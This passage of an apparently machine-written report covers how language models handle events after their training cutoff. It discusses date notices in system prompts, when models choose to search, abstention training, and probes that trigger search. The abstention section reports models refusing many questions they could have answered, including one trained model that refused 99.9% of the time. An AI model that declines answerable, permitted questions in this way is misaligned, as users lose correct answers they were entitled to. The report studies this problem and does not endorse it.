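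When the model claims to know an answer but the probe classifies the question as post-cutoff, there is good reason to search, provided the probe has passed the added-value test. The disagreement isn't evidence of deception, because the probe may be wrong or the model may have no access to what the probe reads. When the model says it doesn't know but the probe classifies the question as pre-cutoff, overriding the abstention would be a mistake, since half of the answers in such cases were wrong in the example. It is better to ask again with answer options or look the fact up.

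All of this requires access to the activations, which outside researchers can get by running models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Services that offer closed models return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so only the developer can train a probe on GPT-5 or give users the probe's score. Researchers can't simply reuse a probe trained on one model with another, because the same direction in the activations generally means something different in each.

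Probes take little compute when a model's activations are accessible. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, once they had collected the activations. Using a probe takes a single pass over the question, whereas measuring agreement between answers typically requires generating 10 to 20 of them. Llama 3.3 70B would be a natural first subject for the missing experiment because its weights are public, its correctness probe worked on several kinds of facts, and FinDendro already includes the model's claims about dated facts.

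## Dates in prompts, web search and training to abstain

Most measures that developers use today need no access to a model's activations. Developers write the current date and the training cutoff into the prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or train it to decline when it doesn't know.

### What developers put in the prompt

Anthropic publishes some of the instructions that its apps place before a conversation with Claude. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is Anthropic's Indonesian page with the prompts in English. The prompt dated 9 November gives the model a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of May 2026 and has a placeholder that software fills with the current date. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when speaking with a person on the current date. For questions such as who holds an office, the model should give its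 latest information, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search. According to the prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't check.

This rule should prevent flat denials, but strict neutrality ignores the evidence in the user's question. If someone asks why a leader resigned, "I can't check that, but you may well be right" would often be better calibrated. Neutrality is safer when the user is repeating a false rumor.

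According to the prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Claude also "says it doesn't know rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a figure, name or fact.

Anthropic also adds notices about particular events to its prompts. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The Opus 5 prompt describes the suspension, says it came after the model's cutoff, and instructs the model not to deny it. An older notice stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that Claude 4.6 would otherwise have denied this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the notice for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff. Such notices help only with events the developer expects people to ask about.

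Google may do something similar. A Gemini 3 Flash template that the website Tabbit attributes to Google gives the cutoff as January 2025 and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year." It also tells the model to use the current date when it writes search queries.

Anthropic does not report how much its prompts reduce denials or invented answers, and related experiments have mixed results. On FinDendro, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming knowledge when told to answer as if the month in question had not yet begun, so an instruction can change what a model claims. However, a date in the prompt seldom changed the year implied by a model's verbs, and when Alessa and colleagues told small models their cutoff, the models became more doubtful about older news too. The cutoff given in the prompt also has to be right. GPT-4o's answer about the meeting between Biden and Xi suggests that a date that is too early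 can keep a model from using what it knows, and a date that is too late might encourage guessing.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts apply only to some chats with web search turned off, and chats with search use unpublished versions. Developers who use Claude through its API don't get these prompts, so they have to supply the date and any such instructions themselves. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date comes only a few lines from the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt. This probably saves money, because a company can store the model's processing of the unchanging text before the date and reuse it for every conversation.

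### Deciding when to search

OpenAI advises developers who need current information to turn on its web search tool, which it says the model "will automatically utilize." Turning on the tool doesn't guarantee a search, though, because the model or a separate router usually decides question by question. One possible failure CJR lists is that a model wrongly infers that its training data will be enough, which may have happened with the questions about Maduro. Overconfidence in an outdated answer can therefore prevent the search that would correct it.

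In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured these decisions with 200 multiple-choice questions they wrote from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs. One question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions covered well-known facts. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain, and the models could use their developers' own search tools.

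GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but on only 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. It abstained on 90 others and answered the remaining 62 from memory. Its published accuracy implies that about 20 of the answers from memory were wrong. Its main fault was therefore abstaining without searching, since its searches nearly always led to correct answers, though it may have searched on the easier questions.

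The comparison isn't entirely fair to Mistral. The researchers told the models to search only for current information or for obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a coding mistake. Grok received it and still searched, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. The study also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its records of when those two searched were unreliable.

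*LLMLagBench* warns that a model with search may overlook questions that are only implicitly about recent events. The experiment partly confirms this. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", against one of the 200 well-known facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by

$$\mathrm{NAS}=\frac{\text{aware}-\text{unaware}}{\text{news questions}}.$$

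An answer counts as "aware" if the model searched and was right. It counts as "unaware" if the model did not search and then abstained, answered wrongly, or gave a poor reason for a right answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 questions without one. Some of that drop could come from failed searches, which count as neither aware nor unaware. Still, a user who asks about a new event without dating it is probably less protected.

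Differences between products are just as large on ordinary requests. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from conversations that users had donated. A language model graded the factual accuracy of the replies on a scale up to 5. For prompts where a model had searched, the researchers also graded its replies with search turned off.

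| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality with search | Factuality on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Most of these prompts were not about the news, so GPT-5.3-chat's low search count doesn't show that it skipped searches it needed. Claude searched most, and its replies were slightly less accurate. Amani and colleagues found that replies without a search scored highest, and took this to mean that the models judge well when they can rely on memory. But those prompts may have been easier. Testing the models' judgment would require making them search on those prompts and checking whether the replies improved.

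The researchers also swapped search instructions between OpenAI models, using versions that other people had extracted. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. A developer can therefore change how often a model searches by changing its prompt, but much of the tendency comes from the model. Anthropic may also be trying to change how often its models search. An unofficial comparison of its unpublished prompts, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, shows a new section named "search_first" near the top in April 2026.

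### When the search results disagree

A model that searches the web may still pick the wrong page. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, while Qwen3-8B gained only four points. Almost half of the questions came from a set in which each question had been revised until leading models failed it, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

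To find the cause of a failure, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only that evidence, and if it succeeded, reran it with the other pages added. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common cause of failure was conflicting pages, even though the search had also returned the necessary evidence.

Preferring the newest page doesn't solve this. One question was about the record for Grammy wins for Album of the Year. A page from before February 2024 gives a tie between two sound engineers, which is now out of date. A 2026 page names Taylor Swift as the record holder, but only among artists, which answers a different question. The test's own reference answers also went out of date, and changed facts accounted for 76% of the mistakes the researchers found in them.

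### Adjusting confidence to how long facts last

A product could also lower a model's confidence according to how long a fact of that kind usually lasts. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict this, mostly from the dates attached to facts in Wikidata. If $c$ is the original confidence, $d$ the duration of the fact and $m$ the time since training, the adjusted confidence is

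$$c_m=c\,\bigl(1-P(d\le m)\bigr).$$

(The formula printed in the paper omits the "1 −", but the worked example includes it.)

Suppose someone asks in 2021 who sang the national anthem at the Super Bowl, and a system trained in 2018 answers "Pink" with 80% confidence. The event is annual, so the predictor estimates a 90% chance that the answer has changed within three years. The adjusted confidence is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. For the world's tallest building, the predicted chance of a change is only 5%, so 90% confidence falls to about 85%.

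Zhang and Choi tested the method on 322 questions from a dataset called SituatedQA. About half of the answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. One system, T5, answered from its weights, and the other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their expected calibration errors were:

| System | No adjustment | Same reduction for every answer | Adjusted by predicted duration | Adjusted with knowledge of which answers had changed |
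|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| DPR | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.172 |

The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 50% to 60%. The table gives 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, and the figures of 56% and 60% are results in its last column that no real system could achieve. Much of the gain came from lowering confidence overall, since reducing it by the same amount for every answer achieved about 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The adjustment barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stayed at 0.77 for T5 and rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for DPR.

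The predictions were more useful for deciding when to look something up. T5 passed a question to a system with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia only if the answer was predicted to be at least 50% likely to have changed. Together, they answered 20.5% of questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when the newer copy was always used. That difference is only three questions, but the combined approach needed the newer copy for fewer than half of all questions.

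The method ignores how long an answer had already been true. If a mayor had served three years of a four-year term when training ended, the term would end a year later, but a predictor that outputs "four years" would still leave the confidence unchanged two years after training ended. The method also needs an earlier answer that could go out of date, so it can't help with questions about new events. Zhang and Choi left such questions out.

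The probes for changed facts that Elbadry and colleagues described in 2026 serve the same purpose using activations. They also apply only to facts that had an earlier answer.

### Training a model to decline

Meta described an early method for training a model to abstain in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. Meta took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write questions about them and sampled several answers to each. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline. All of these questions concern text from before the cutoff, so the method teaches a model to abstain on facts it failed to learn, and it helps with later events only if the habit carries over to them.

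Training to abstain may carry over to some extent to questions about events after the cutoff. On *LLMLagBench*, two Llama 3.1 models declined more than 80% of the questions from after their last changepoints, although other parts of their training could also be responsible. But on FinDendro, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know figures from well after its measured knowledge ended. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention carries over poorly between subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it. This erosion happened in the Polish model built on Mistral's Small 3.2.

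Newer methods use reinforcement learning. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tries to remove the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues described. Telling models in the prompt about a penalty for wrong answers was not enough to stop them from guessing. On school mathematics problems, leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, even with penalties as large as 100 points. With that penalty, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, so these models would have scored better by always abstaining.

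Building the penalty into the training reward worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and it learned to attempt the ones it could solve reliably and decline others. But a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so this result doesn't show that the same training would help with news the model hasn't seen.

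The reward for refusing is hard to set. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports experiments on models that search before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals produced refusal rates of only 10% to 13%. In reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, refusing should give a higher expected reward only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%. The model's chance may have been below that level early in training, and once a model refuses everything, training cannot reinforce answering, even if answering would bring a higher reward.

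Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for small models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that 100 steps of such training on a model with three billion weights took about 20 hours of processor time on data-center chips.

The main drawback is that the model declines questions it could have answered. Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4 abstained on 95% of the SituatedQA questions whose answers had changed, but also on 79% of those whose answers had not. GPT-6-Astra was similarly cautious on *FinCutBench*. Even a low rate of unnecessary refusals can lose many right answers, because most questions are not about recent events. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are post-cutoff and the model would get them all wrong, while it would get 90% of the other 950 right. Training that makes it decline 95% of the post-cutoff questions and a random 5% of the rest would prevent about 52 errors and lose about 43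 right answers. If the model offered to search instead of just declining, users could recover many of those 43.

### Letting a probe start the search

A probe could trigger a search before the model writes anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They gave six Qwen and Llama models tasks that sometimes required a tool, including arithmetic, tracing a program and looking up facts. They labeled the tool necessary if a model failed the task without it. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last prompt token for 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96.

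Their system uses the result to write the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and then lets the model continue. This cut tool use by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

Instructions controlled tool use much less precisely. When told that tools were expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer necessary calls as well as fewer unnecessary ones, and its accuracy fell about 2.5 times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. When Sun and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described calls without making valid ones.

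The test differs from the cutoff problem in two ways. These models used tools too often, while an overconfident model searches too rarely. Lowering the probe's threshold would trigger more searches, but the headline result doesn't measure how many errors that would prevent. The hard factual questions were about invented people and events, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting unfamiliar names. A new event in a famous person's life would be a harder case.

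Using a cutoff probe to trigger searches is therefore still a proposal. Its value would depend on how well search works as well as on the probe. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's own answer is wrong, $q$ the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and $h$ the chance that a search spoils a right one. Each search then prevents, on average,

$$pq-(1-p)h$$

errors. In the previous section's invented example, the model claimed to know 140 answers, and the probe flagged 50 of them, 80% of which were wrong. The other 90 had an error rate of 10%. With $q=0.6$ and $h=0.05$, searching on the 50 flagged answers would prevent about 24 errors, while searching on the other 90 would prevent about one.

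A fair trial would mix dated questions from after the model's effective cutoff with older ones, and give every method the same number of searches. It would compare the probe with the model's own decision to search and with a simple rule that searches whenever the question contains a recent year or a word like "latest". Questions without such cues matter most, since GPT-5 mini and Grok scored worst on those. If the product can't search, it could show a warning when the probe flags a question, and the trial could count the warnings that appear on correct answers.
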